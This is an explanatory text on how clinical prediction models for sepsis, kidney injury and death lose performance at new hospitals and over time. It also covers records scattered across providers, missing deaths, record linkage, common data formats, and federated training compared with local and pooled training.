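A simple before-and-after comparison can also understate the loss. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) tested an LSTM (long short-term memory) network that predicts septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. An LSTM is a recurrent network, like GRU-D. The data came from MIMIC-III in Boston and Amsterdam University Medical Centers. The figures are AUROCs.

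| Tested in | Trained locally | Trained on both hospitals | Trained at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.746 | 0.595 |
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.765 |

The Boston network scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.765 in Amsterdam, where a locally trained network scored 0.885. An Amsterdam hospital would therefore lose 0.12 by importing the Boston network instead of training its own. The Amsterdam network scored only 0.595 in Boston. It was trained on about a tenth as many patients with septic shock, and blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data, compared with 0.5% of the Boston data. The 0.83 figure comes from the Boston network's original publication, so comparisons with it are less exact than the others.

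Positive predictive value differed far more between hospitals than AUROC did. Septic shock accounted for 8.8% of the hourly test records in Boston and 0.55% in Amsterdam. The local networks' alerts were correct 17% of the time in Boston and 2% in Amsterdam, although the Amsterdam network had the higher AUROC.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.860 when Tan and colleagues tested it on both sets of patients together, higher than in either city alone. The combined figure probably overstates its performance. Septic shock is 16 times as common in the Boston records, so a network can raise its combined AUROC by giving Boston patients higher risk scores, even if it ranks patients within each city no better. For a hospital, the relevant figures are those within each city, 0.746 and 0.844 in the table.

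### Kidney injury in Korea and Boston

Some models keep their AUROC at other hospitals. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, trained three networks on 83,085 admissions at Ilsan Hospital in Korea, then tested them at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on 5,623 stays from MIMIC-IV. Some of the researchers work for AITRICS, a company in Seoul.

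| Test data | Patients with kidney injury | AUROC at onset | AUROC 72 hours before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilsan | 11.4% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Chuncheon | 10.7% | 0.82–0.91 | 0.63–0.78 |
| MIMIC-IV | 4.9% | 0.96 | 0.60–0.71 |

At the onset of kidney injury, the neural networks did as well in Boston as in Ilsan, while logistic regression and XGBoost fell to 0.63 and 0.69. But the record at onset extends up to the moment when creatinine meets the definition of kidney injury, so the task is closer to detection than to prediction. Three days before onset, when a warning would be more useful, the networks lost most of their advantage, and in Chuncheon logistic regression and XGBoost both beat all three networks.

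The inclusion criteria may also have made prediction at onset easier for the networks. Lee and colleagues required at least 72 hours of data before the injury for patients who developed it, but only 12 hours for the others. The median stay in their MIMIC-IV sample was 1.6 days. A network could therefore have partly learned to recognize long stays. The drop at 72 hours would fit this explanation, though early prediction is also harder for medical reasons.

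### Why AUROC can hide harm

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. A hospital that uses the model acts on an alert threshold, which can stop working even when the order stays mostly the same.

At the onset of kidney injury, the kidney networks had about the same AUROC in Boston as in Ilsan, but their positive predictive value fell from between 40% and 61% to between 21% and 33%, partly because kidney injury was less common in Boston. Three days before onset, the best network in Boston still had an AUROC of 0.71. But Lee and colleagues kept the alert threshold from Ilsan, and at that threshold the network flagged 98% of the patients who developed kidney injury and 93% of those who did not. Only 5% of the alerts were correct, about the same as picking patients at random.

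The model with the highest AUROC can be the least usable. Lee and colleagues simulated continuous monitoring with a threshold of 0.5. The network with the highest AUROC in Ilsan, 0.961, alerted for over 98% of patients without kidney injury, while a network with an AUROC of 0.924 alerted for under 8%. A better threshold would have helped the first network, but a hospital can only choose one by testing the model on its own patients.

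Epic's second sepsis model needed a score threshold of 14 in Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth to detect 60% of sepsis cases at each. Using MetroHealth's threshold in Michigan would have missed more than 40% of the sepsis patients there. The model's AUROC in Michigan would still have been 0.82, because AUROC does not depend on the chosen threshold.

AUROC can also miss the harm of late alerts, as in the Michigan data on treatment orders. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the entries' AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on the organizers' other score, which rewarded timely predictions, the models did worse than making no predictions at all. The average AUROC loss of 0.037 in the meta-analysis can therefore accompany much larger losses in practice. That average covers the 82 of 84 studies that reported AUROC, and only 45 of the 84 reported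 positive predictive value.

### Changes over time

The same shifts occur within a single hospital over time. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals replaced ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10, and the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model trained on the old codes no longer received 250.00, although the patients had not changed. Engineers can translate old codes into new ones, but ICD-10 is far more detailed, so many old codes have several possible replacements.

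New record software has a similar effect. The Boston intensive care units that supplied the data for MIMIC-III changed their bedside system in 2008, and the two systems use different identifiers for the same measurement. If engineers do not match the identifiers, heart rates from the new system will be missing from the model's input. New software can also change which fields staff must complete, and therefore which values are missing.

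The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and during the pandemic, at hospitals in four health systems. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that alerts rose sharply after the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery.

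There are at least two reasons to expect this. COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which also occur in bacterial sepsis. Hospitals also cancelled operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients, so the average score rose. A count of alerts does not show how many were wrong, since severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But every alert takes up staff time, and the extra alerts came when staff were already short of it.

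Not every model drifts quickly. Dutta and colleagues calculated the weekly AUROC of the second version of Epic's model from March to August 2024 and found no decline, although they had trained it on records from early 2023. This was an easy test, because there was no pandemic or change of software during those six months.

A model can also change the data that researchers later use to judge it. The common research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition may count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues note that this could have affected their test of the second version. They found that sepsis rates stayed near their earlier levels at all four health systems, which suggests that the effect was small there. But all four had already been using alerts from the first version,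 so the earlier rates may include the same effect.

### Adapting a model to a new site

Tranchellini and colleagues compared the main ways to bring a network to a new hospital. The simplest is to use it without further training. At the other extreme, the hospital ignores outside models and trains its own. The approaches in between combine outside and local information.

**Fine-tuning** keeps most of the imported network fixed and trains only its last layers on local patients. In a network with 960 inputs, one layer of 100 nodes and one output, this means adjusting 101 parameters out of about 96,000. So few parameters need little data, but the first layer still processes inputs in the old hospital's way. If it learned to expect band neutrophils between 0 and 10%, the last layer can do little with values up to 100%. (Other researchers often use the word for further training of any part of a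 network.)

Retraining starts from the imported parameters and adjusts all of them. The network can then learn new meanings for its inputs, but with few patients it may also memorize them. Tranchellini and colleagues reduced this risk by using smaller training steps and randomly switching off more nodes during training.

**Pooled training** combines the patients of both hospitals into one training set. The larger hospital then dominates unless engineers give its patients less weight.

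**Domain adaptation** also uses both sets of patients, but adds a penalty that makes the network represent them in similar ways:

total loss = loss on old patients + loss on new patients + λ × difference between the two hospitals' internal features

The internal features are the outputs of the layers before the final prediction. One version of the penalty, CORAL (correlation alignment), compares how these features vary together. Suppose two of them have a covariance of 0.8 at the old hospital and 0.2 at the new one. Training with the penalty adjusts the earlier layers to bring the two covariances closer, while the other terms in the loss keep the features useful for prediction. Another version, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), compares the features' overall distributions. Engineers have to tune λ, the number that sets the penalty's strength. Too strong a penalty can erase real differences,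 for example if the new hospital's patients are sicker.

The table sums up what each approach requires and how it ranked for sepsis.

| Approach | Needed from the original site | Needed from the new site for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Trained model | Nothing | Useful mainly when local data are very scarce |
| Fine-tuning | Trained model | Labelled stays | Consistently weak |
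| Retraining | Trained model | Labelled stays | Best with up to 8,000 local stays |
| Domain adaptation | Patient data | Labelled stays | Best with 8,000 to 32,000 |
| Pooled training | Patient data | Labelled stays | Second best with up to 8,000; highest AUROC above 32,000 |
| Local training | Nothing | Many labelled stays | Competitive above 32,000 |

With the least local data, retraining and pooled training beat fine-tuning and direct use by up to 14% in AUROC. With a moderate amount of local data, domain adaptation beat retraining and fine-tuning by 3% to 8%, and its results varied least.

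The exact boundaries are less certain than they appear in the table. HiRID's test set contains only 170 stays with sepsis, so small differences there could be due to chance. HiRID is also too small to supply a local training set of 32,000 stays. All the results above that size therefore come from transferring a network or data from the smallest collection to a larger one, and a bigger outside source might have helped more. The researchers applied one definition of sepsis everywhere and did not study differences in labels. The poor result for fine-tuning is the most useful finding because fine-tuning was the standard method in earlier work.

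Privacy rules, rather than accuracy, often determine how a hospital adapts a model. A hospital can usually obtain a trained model more easily than another hospital's patient records, so its options are to fine-tune or retrain the model on its own data, unless the sites use federated learning, which exchanges model parameters instead of records. Smaller hospitals may also lack enough data. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning its second sepsis model, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000.

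### Whether a shared foundation model reduces the need

A foundation model pretrained on unlabelled health records from many hospitals might lower these requirements, because its training data would cover a wide range of testing and coding habits. A new hospital would then need labelled patients only to train a small final layer. It would need none if the model predicts by generating patients' possible futures, as Epic's Comet does.

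There is little direct evidence on how a shared model compares with a locally trained one at hospitals outside the pretraining data. The closest result so far in this account is from AID-MAE, the masked autoencoder. It predicted deaths in the PhysioNet data, with its encoder frozen after training on MIMIC-IV, barely better than a logistic regression trained on the PhysioNet data (0.731 against 0.727). The PhysioNet patients also came from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC-IV patients, in earlier years, so this tested a change of dataset more than a change of hospital. A fair test would compare the two kinds of model at new hospitals with increasing numbers of local patients, as Tranchellini and colleagues did for smaller networks.

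A hospital that uses a pretrained model must still translate its own codes and units into the model's tokens, and an error in that translation has an effect similar to the 2015 change of codes. A generative model predicts what staff will record, so if a hospital codes pneumonia half as often as the pretraining sites, the predicted risks will be about double the rate in its records.

The hospital also needs labelled patients to check the model and set a threshold, wherever the model was developed. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, it needs around 92 patients with the outcome. Finding that many would take about 1,300 encounters at Oregon's rate of sepsis and about 4,200 at MetroHealth's.

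## Patient records spread over many institutions

Even a hospital with enough patients to train and test a model usually holds only part of each patient's history. Many people see a family doctor in one place, have an operation in another and go to whichever emergency department is nearest. Each provider keeps its own record, and a model trained at one of them has no access to the rest.

### One patient, three records

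An invented 62-year-old man uses three American providers that do not share records.

| Provider | Reason for care | What its record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Family practice | Type 2 diabetes | Diabetes code, metformin, yearly blood tests |
| County hospital | Heart attack | Heart attack code, a stent, heart scans |
| University hospital | Knee replacement | Knee arthritis code, the operation, a normal blood count |

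Suppose the university hospital wants a model to predict serious complications after surgery. Developers often turn diagnoses into a table with one column per code, which holds a 1 if the patient has the code and a 0 otherwise. The man has a 0 for diabetes and a 0 for heart attack, just like a man who never had either disease. A missing laboratory value leaves an empty cell, but nothing marks a missing diagnosis, either in the table or in a token sequence.

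The model then underestimates the risk of patients like him. Suppose 1,000 people have the operation and 200 of them have diabetes, but the hospital has a diabetes code for only 100 of them. Complications occur in 20% of patients with diabetes and 5% of the others. Among the 900 patients without a code, the 100 with diabetes have 20 complications and the other 800 have 40. A model that uses only the code gives all 900 a risk of 60/900, or 6.7%, which is a third of the true risk for the 100 whose diabetes is unrecorded.

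The label can be wrong too. If the man dies at home eight months after the operation, his relatives will probably tell his family doctor, but the university hospital's record ends with his last check-up. He is then labeled a survivor in the training data for a model of one-year survival.

### How much care happens elsewhere

Luo, Tarczy-Hornoch and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patients Who Are Likely to Receive Most of Their Care*, used a commercial data feed covering every hospital in the state to measure how much hospital care patients of University of Washington Medicine, an academic health system in Seattle, received within the system. Over six months, its 348,054 adult patients had 123,162 hospital stays and emergency visits, only 31.8% of them within the system. This is probably an extreme case, since academic centres treat many patients referred by other hospitals. But Luo and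 colleagues also cite a five-year study in Massachusetts, in which 56.5% of adult hospital encounters came from patients who had used more than one hospital. In Indiana, the equivalent figure for emergency visits over three years was 40.7%.

Patient records are spread over many institutions even in a national health service. Among English patients who went to hospital more than once within 12 months between 2013 and 2015, 26% attended more than one trust (an organization that runs NHS hospitals), according to *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, an October 2026 review. *Improving data sharing between acute hospitals in England* found record systems from 21 vendors in 152 trusts, 23% of which still used paper.

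*All of Us*, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, gets most of its health records from the organization through which each volunteer enrolled. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared those records with insurance claims for the same people from 2011 to 2021. The table gives the totals in millions for 251,664 participants.

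| | Hospital and clinic records | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Days with care | 30.0 | 32.4 |
| Diagnosis codes | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Procedure codes | 17.4 | 39.6 |
| Drug codes | 30.7 | 20.5 |

The claims and the health records have almost the same number of diagnosis codes but mostly cover different care, so neither is complete. Of all the activity in the two sources, 59.4% fell in months when only one of them had any entry for that patient. Yang and colleagues could compare only monthly counts, so they could not check whether the two sources held the same diagnoses in months when both had entries. The claims were also sparse in 2011 and 2012, which inflates the share of activity that appears only in the health records.

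The size of the gap depends on the patient. Claims added more for participants who were older, poorer, less educated or Hispanic. For people who enrolled through the veterans' health system, the health records contained much more information than the claims. Veterans may get more of their care in one place, or their care may produce fewer insurance claims. Either way, a model trained on the health records alone would have fuller histories for some groups than for others.

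Many providers already share records through exchange networks, but this only partly solves the problem of scattered records. *Health Information Exchange*, a review of work from 2024, describes a comparison of a regional network with one run by a software vendor. The data in the two networks agreed poorly, and sometimes one had a patient's laboratory results while the other had the medication records.

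### Deaths that never reach the record

Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own wards, but many patients die elsewhere. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* points out that American health systems have no systematic way to learn of these deaths.

In *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses*, Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues (2019) measured how missing deaths affect estimates of median survival for 10,195 patients with advanced lung cancer. The patients came from the database of Flatiron Health, a company that collects records from American cancer clinics and adds deaths from outside sources. The reference standard was the National Death Index, which gathers death records from the states. Flatiron's database contained 90.6% of the deaths in the index. The researchers also simulated a less complete database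 by deleting 30% of the deaths Flatiron had captured, which left 63.4% of those in the index.

| Patients | National Death Index | Database with 90.6% of deaths | Simulated database with 63.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum chemotherapy | 9.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Other chemotherapy | 7.7 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Tumour with a KRAS mutation | 23.7 | 24.3 | 33.4 |

Across six groups of patients, the real database overstated median survival by 2.5% to 8.1%, and the simulated one by 36.7% to 53.2%. The standard method assumes that a patient with no recorded death left the study alive at the last visit, for reasons unrelated to health. But 74% of the patients with missing deaths had their last visit within four months of dying, so the visits had stopped because the patients were dying. The simulation gave such patients a random last visit between diagnosis and death. Last visits close to death would have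 added more apparent survival time, so the true error at 63.4% would probably be even larger.

Carrigan and colleagues found that missing deaths caused little bias when they compared two groups from the same database, because both groups were missing deaths at similar rates. The bias was greater when only one group had complete death data. In one such comparison, the ratio of the two groups' death rates was 0.90 with complete data, 0.97 with the real database and 1.26 with the simulated one, which made the group with the lower death rate appear to have the higher one. Pooling training data from two hospitals that record deaths differently creates the same problem, since any feature that identifies the hospital will seem to predict survival.

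The database also missed deaths unevenly. By the study's count, it lacked 14.6% of deaths among Black patients and 7.8% among White patients. The missing share ranged from 5% in the Midwest to 18% in the West. Because these label errors vary by race and region, a model trained on them would learn to underestimate the risk of death for Black patients and people in the West.

Flatiron's figure is high because the company buys outside death data, which many hospitals don't do. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region*, examined 904,581 patients whom two Texas health systems had both treated. They combined the two systems' death records with a file from the US Social Security Administration. The three sources together listed 19,691 deaths between 2007 and 2020.

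| Source of the death record | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Health system A only | 10,697 |
| Health system B only | 1,017 |
| Federal file only | 3,972 |
| Two of the three | 3,796 |
| All three | 209 |

System B recorded only 20% of these deaths. A model trained on its labels would predict risks of death about a fifth as high as they should be. Part of the difference arose because patients had moved from System B to System A before they died. The federal file is no longer a good remedy on its own, because since November 2011 its public version has left out deaths known only from state records.

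Epic's Cosmos, the largest of the record collections, has the same weakness. Nagarathnam and colleagues note that it may lack deaths at home unless someone reports them later. Their model therefore gives a recorded death its own token and continues every other patient's sequence with tokens that each mark six months without recorded events, up to the date when data collection ended. As a result, a healthy person who avoids doctors and a person whose death at home went unreported get the same ending. The model predicted deaths in hospice, hospital and outpatient settings with AUROCs of 0.821 to 0.942, but these scores measure only how well it predicts recorded deaths.

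### Selecting patients with complete records

One response is to train only on patients whose records look complete, such as those with at least one diagnosis, one drug and several visits. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) tested all 65,536 combinations of 16 such filters on 12 million patients from seven health systems. Patients with one kind of data tended to have other kinds too. Of patients with at least one drug on file, 90.9% also had a diagnosis, compared with 35.0% of all patients.

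Weber and colleagues then applied the filters to the claims of seven million members of an insurer. An insurer receives a bill for nearly all covered care, wherever it takes place, so a member with few claims probably needed little care. Most of the filters still removed many members whose data were complete, and the members who remained were older and more often female. When a patient's record is short, these filters cannot distinguish a healthy person from an ill person who gets care elsewhere.

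In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) showed how strongly the amount of data in a patient's record depends on how ill the patient is. They studied 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at Columbia University's hospitals in New York. Before an operation, an anaesthetist examines the patient and rates their health from class 1 (healthy) upwards. Class 4 means a severe disease that constantly threatens life. The rating draws on the examination as well as the record, so missing data affects it less than it would affect a count of diagnosis codes.

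In the year before the anaesthetic, the sickest patients (class 4) had laboratory results on an average of 9.4 days, compared with 2.9 days for the healthiest (class 1). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, urgency and type of admission, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with results as class 1 patients and 6.85 times as many days with drug orders. More than half of all patients had no drug orders, so requiring at least one would exclude most of the sample.

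In an invented example, a hospital has 900 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die within a year, and 100 very ill ones, of whom 20% die. The overall death rate is 3.8%. A filter that requires five days with laboratory results keeps 10% of the healthy patients and 60% of the ill ones, which leaves 90 healthy and 60 ill patients. The death rate among these 150 is 9.2%. If a model trained on them cannot fully distinguish the two groups using its inputs, it will predict risks that are too high for most of the hospital's patients.

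Filters can also change the racial make-up of the data. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 filters one at a time to four datasets with almost 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. Requiring six years of observation left only 18% of all patients there. In the *All of Us* data, by contrast, most racial and ethnic groups followed similar patterns. The researchers did not train models, so they could not measure how much accuracy each group would lose.

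Luo and colleagues tried to select patients by where they were likely to seek care, rather than by how much data they had. The best rule kept patients who had a primary care doctor in the health system and lived within five miles of one of its hospitals. Among these patients, 69.4% of hospital encounters were within the system, compared with 31.8% among all the system's patients. This rule is better than requiring a minimum number of tests because healthy people can satisfy it. However, it keeps only 16% of patients, all living near a Seattle hospital, and still misses almost a third of their hospital encounters.

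### Linking records of the same person

Record linkage can recover the missing part of a patient's history by finding the same person in two databases. Hospitals in the United States have no shared patient number, so a program has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. All of these can contain errors, and names and addresses can also change.

The classic method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized in 1969, gives each field a weight based on two probabilities, m and u. m is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people.

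weight if the field agrees = log₂(m/u)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

Each additional point doubles the odds that the records match. The table uses invented but plausible values.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 14.3 | −5.6 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | 8.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6.5 | −3.3 |
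| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.01 | 6.3 | −2.3 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −5.6 |

A woman marries and takes a new surname, but stays at the same address. Her old and new records score 14.3 − 4.3 + 6.5 + 6.3 + 1.0 = 23.8. If the other database holds 500,000 people and she is one of them, the odds that a randomly chosen record is hers are 1 in 500,000, or −18.9 on the same scale. Adding this to her score gives 4.9, which means odds of about 30 to 1 that the two records are both hers, or a probability of 97%. If she had also moved, the score would fall to 15.2 and the probability to about 7%, so the program would probably miss the match.

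The sum is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently. Twin sisters who live together share a birth date, surname, postcode and sex, and differ only in first name. Their records score 27.2, which is higher than the score for the married woman's own two records.

Privacy rules often forbid sending names. In the *All of Us* study, software joined each person's details into a string and ran it through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same code (a hash) but is hard to reverse. The first hash used the surname, first initial, sex and date of birth. The second replaced both names with their Soundex codes, which are the same for similar-sounding names. Two records matched only if both hashes agreed. Hashes don't show whether two inputs were similar, so one wrong digit in the date of birth prevents a match. A misspelt surname also prevents one, because the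 first hash requires the exact spelling.

Measuring the error rates requires pairs of records whose owners are already known from an independent source. The recent linkages by Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give only indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues found a match in the claims data for 95% of eligible participants. This rate excludes the 3.5% of participants who were ineligible because they shared both codes with somebody else. An earlier attempt with the same data company matched only 41%, so it probably missed more than half of the people it could have found. A match rate of 95% does not show how many of the matches are correct.

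A visit after a patient's recorded death can be a sign that the death was matched to the wrong person. In the Texas study, 8.5% of the deaths linked from the federal file belonged to patients who visited one of the health systems more than a year later. For deaths that the health systems had recorded themselves, the figures were 1.2% and 0.4%. Wang and colleagues warn that their linkage could join people with similar names, though errors in the file or misuse of a dead person's identity could also explain the visits. If false matches explain most of the difference, around 7% of the linked deaths belong to someone else. The true share could be higher, because this check misses false matches when the living patient makes no later visits.

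Missed matches and false matches harm training data in different ways. After a missed match, one person appears as two patients, each with half a history, and a death recorded in one database is not linked to the history in the other. If one half is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model is also tested on a patient it was trained on, which can inflate its results. A false match merges two people, so a healthy woman's record may include someone else's cancer or date of death. Raising the score required for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. For a rare outcome such as death, false matches are usually the greater danger, because a few wrongly recorded deaths among many survivors can make up a large share of the positive labels.

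### Inferring diagnoses that another provider holds

If linkage is possible for some patients, a network can learn from them what is typically missing for the rest. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, used two sources with overlapping patients, of the kind that an insurer and a care provider might hold. They trained their network, Denoise2Impute-T, as follows:

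1. For each of 445,345 patients in both sources, they listed 993 diagnosis codes as present (1) or absent (0). The input was the list from the first source. The target was a merged list, with a 1 wherever either source had the code.
2. The network compared all the codes of a patient with each other and gave a probability for every code. A patient with codes for obesity and high blood sugar, for example, would get a high probability of diabetes.
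3. Errors on codes that were absent from the input but present in the merged list counted double in the loss. The researchers also hid a random 30% of the input during training.
4. In a second stage, the network learned a separate threshold for each code. Below the threshold the code stays at 0, and above it the network's probability replaces the 0.

The thresholds are there because most zeros are correct. Filling in every zero would give healthy people small amounts of hundreds of diseases.

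Han and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. They report it as a percentage, and random guessing scores about the code's frequency. Averaged over the 993 codes, the first source alone scored 51.9 against the merged list, and the network's output scored 65.5. Part of this gain may arise because graded probabilities tend to score higher on this measure than a plain 0 or 1. A simpler network scored 61.9.

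The benefit for later predictions was much smaller. On 1.67 million patients, a model that predicts hospital readmission improved from 20.7 to 21.5. The researchers also predicted individual diagnoses from a patient's other codes and included the merged lists as a comparison.

| Diagnosis to predict | First source only | With inferred codes | With the merged lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 78.5 | 79.7 | 90.8 |
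| Atrial fibrillation | 40.9 | 42.7 | 58.4 |
| Asthma | 47.3 | 48.5 | 73.6 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 61.9 | 63.9 | 80.0 |

Across the seven chronic diseases tested, inference closed 5% to 15% of the gap between using one source of records and using two. This is expected because the network can only infer what a patient's known codes already suggest. If the university hospital has records only of the man's knee problem, no network can infer his heart attack from them. The merged lists may also miss diagnoses held by a third provider, and the method assumes every recorded code is correct.

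### Common data formats

Linked or pooled records are of little use if institutions describe the same event differently. Three standards deal with different parts of this problem.

Under OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), a hospital sorts its data into standard tables for visits, conditions, drugs, measurements and so on, and maps its local codes to standard concepts. The old code 250.00 and the new code E11.9 can then both map to type 2 diabetes. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for sending records between systems. *All of Us* uses FHIR to fetch records for volunteers who enrolled outside a hospital, then converts them to OMOP. MEDS (Medical Event Data Standard) is a minimal format for machine learning, in which each event has a patient, a time, a code and possibly a number. It standardizes the layout but not the codes, so two hospitals can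 both use MEDS and still have no diabetes code in common.

Mapping several local codes to one standard concept loses detail. OMOP keeps the original code in a separate column, but a model trained on the standard concepts does not receive it. Mapping can also drop events that have no suitable concept. The Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format (CLIF), a newer standard for intensive care, maps each hospital's codes to a minimum set of shared items and loses anything outside that set.

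Mapping can also hide differences between units of measurement. In the latest Cosmos model, Nagarathnam and colleagues calculate the cut-offs for a laboratory test separately for each unit, and the token records only the test and the group the result falls in. This avoids converting units and prevents the kind of error that a stray µmol/L value causes. But if the laboratories that use one unit mostly serve sicker patients, a middle-group result in that unit is worse than one in the other unit, even though both get the same token.

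Changing the format of records does not correct mistakes in the codes themselves. Han and colleagues randomly chose eight diagnosis codes, each present in more than 6% of patients. One was V22, which they describe by its ICD-10 meaning, a motorcycle rider injured in a collision. Such a high rate of motorcycle injuries is hard to believe. V22 means normal pregnancy in the older ICD-9, so the data probably mix the two versions.

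Few studies train the same model with and without a common data format, so there is little direct evidence on how much one improves a model. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* shows how much hospitals still differ once they share a format. All its data were in the CLIF format, yet the AUROC of a standard decision-tree model fell by an average of 0.079 when it was applied to another health system. The AUROC of a generative model trained on token sequences fell by 0.025.

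### Training without moving the records

Hospitals that may not share patient data can still train a network together through federated learning, by exchanging only its parameters. The basic method, federated averaging, works like this:

1. A central server creates a network with random weights and sends a copy to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own patients for a fixed number of steps.
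3. Each site sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages each weight across sites, and larger sites count for more. If a site with 30,000 patients returns 0.2 for some weight and a site with 10,000 returns 0.6, the average is (30,000 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.6) / 40,000 = 0.3.
5. The server sends the averaged network to all sites, and the next round begins.

The result can differ from what training on pooled records would give. Suppose a model has a single weight w and is trained on data from two hospitals of equal size. The loss is 0.5w² at the first hospital and 4.5(w − 1)² at the second, so the best weights are 0 and 1 respectively. Pooled training minimizes the sum of these losses, which has slope w + 9(w − 1) and is lowest at w = 0.9. This joint optimum is close to the second hospital's because its loss rises much faster when the weight is wrong.

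If each hospital trains to convergence before the server averages, they return 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The total loss there is 1.25, compared with 0.45 at the optimum. Averaging ignores how strongly each hospital's data support its own answer. More rounds do not help, because both hospitals start from 0.5 and return 0 and 1 again.

Averaging more often helps. The table shows where w settles for different numbers of training steps per hospital in each round. Each step moves w by 0.1 times the slope of that hospital's own loss.

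| Steps between averages | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| Until fully trained | 0.50 |

With one training step per round, federated averaging gives the same result as pooled training, but the sites have to exchange weights after every step. Real networks have millions of weights and need thousands of steps, so engineers let each site take several steps between exchanges and accept some drift to reduce communication.

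Several methods try to reduce it. FedProx adds a penalty to each hospital's loss that grows as its weight moves away from the shared one:

local loss + (μ/2) × (w − shared w)²

If both hospitals in the example fully minimize this penalized loss in every round, the shared weight settles at 9(1 + μ) / (18 + 10μ). That is 0.5 without a penalty, 0.64 with μ = 1 and 0.83 with μ = 9. But with a stronger penalty, the weight moves less in each round, so training takes more rounds.

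Another method, SCAFFOLD, corrects the direction of each step. At w = 0.9, the slope is 0.9 at the first hospital and −0.9 at the second, so ordinary steps would move their weights in opposite directions. SCAFFOLD subtracts each hospital's own slope at the shared weight and adds the average slope, which is 0 here, so both hospitals stay at 0.9. The hospitals have to exchange this extra slope information in every round.

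Other methods change how the server updates the model. FedAvgM adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous one. FedAdam adjusts the size of the update separately for each weight.

### Local, pooled and federated training compared

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, from August 2026, compared these ways of training on 122,251 intensive care hospitalizations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Each network had 76.9 million parameters and learned to predict the next token. The researchers used each network's internal features from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict 12 later events, such as death, mechanical ventilation and low blood pressure. The figures are average AUROCs after one pass through the training data, during which the federated networks went through ten rounds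 of averaging.

| Training | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local records only | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Pooled records | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Federated averaging | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Federated, with momentum (FedAvgM) | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Federated, with FedAdam | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.640 |

Federated averaging came within 0.011 to 0.024 of pooled training. Momentum made no statistically significant difference, and FedAdam did far worse than either. The study did not include FedProx or SCAFFOLD, so it does not show whether correcting for drift would have closed the remaining gap.

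The number of rounds mattered less than the one-weight example might suggest. The mean AUROC was 0.767 when the sites trained separately and the server averaged their weights only once, 0.779 with five rounds, and 0.781 with either ten or fifty. Because a few exchanges of weights gave most of the benefit, the method is practical for hospitals with slow approval processes or limited computing staff.

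Hospitals with plenty of data, though, had hardly anything to gain from training with other hospitals. The federated networks did no better than local ones at Chicago and slightly worse at the other two. Even pooled training scored only 0.013 higher on average than local training, and only 0.006 higher when the researchers trained for five passes. A local decision-tree model scored 0.787 at Chicago, well above the federated network.

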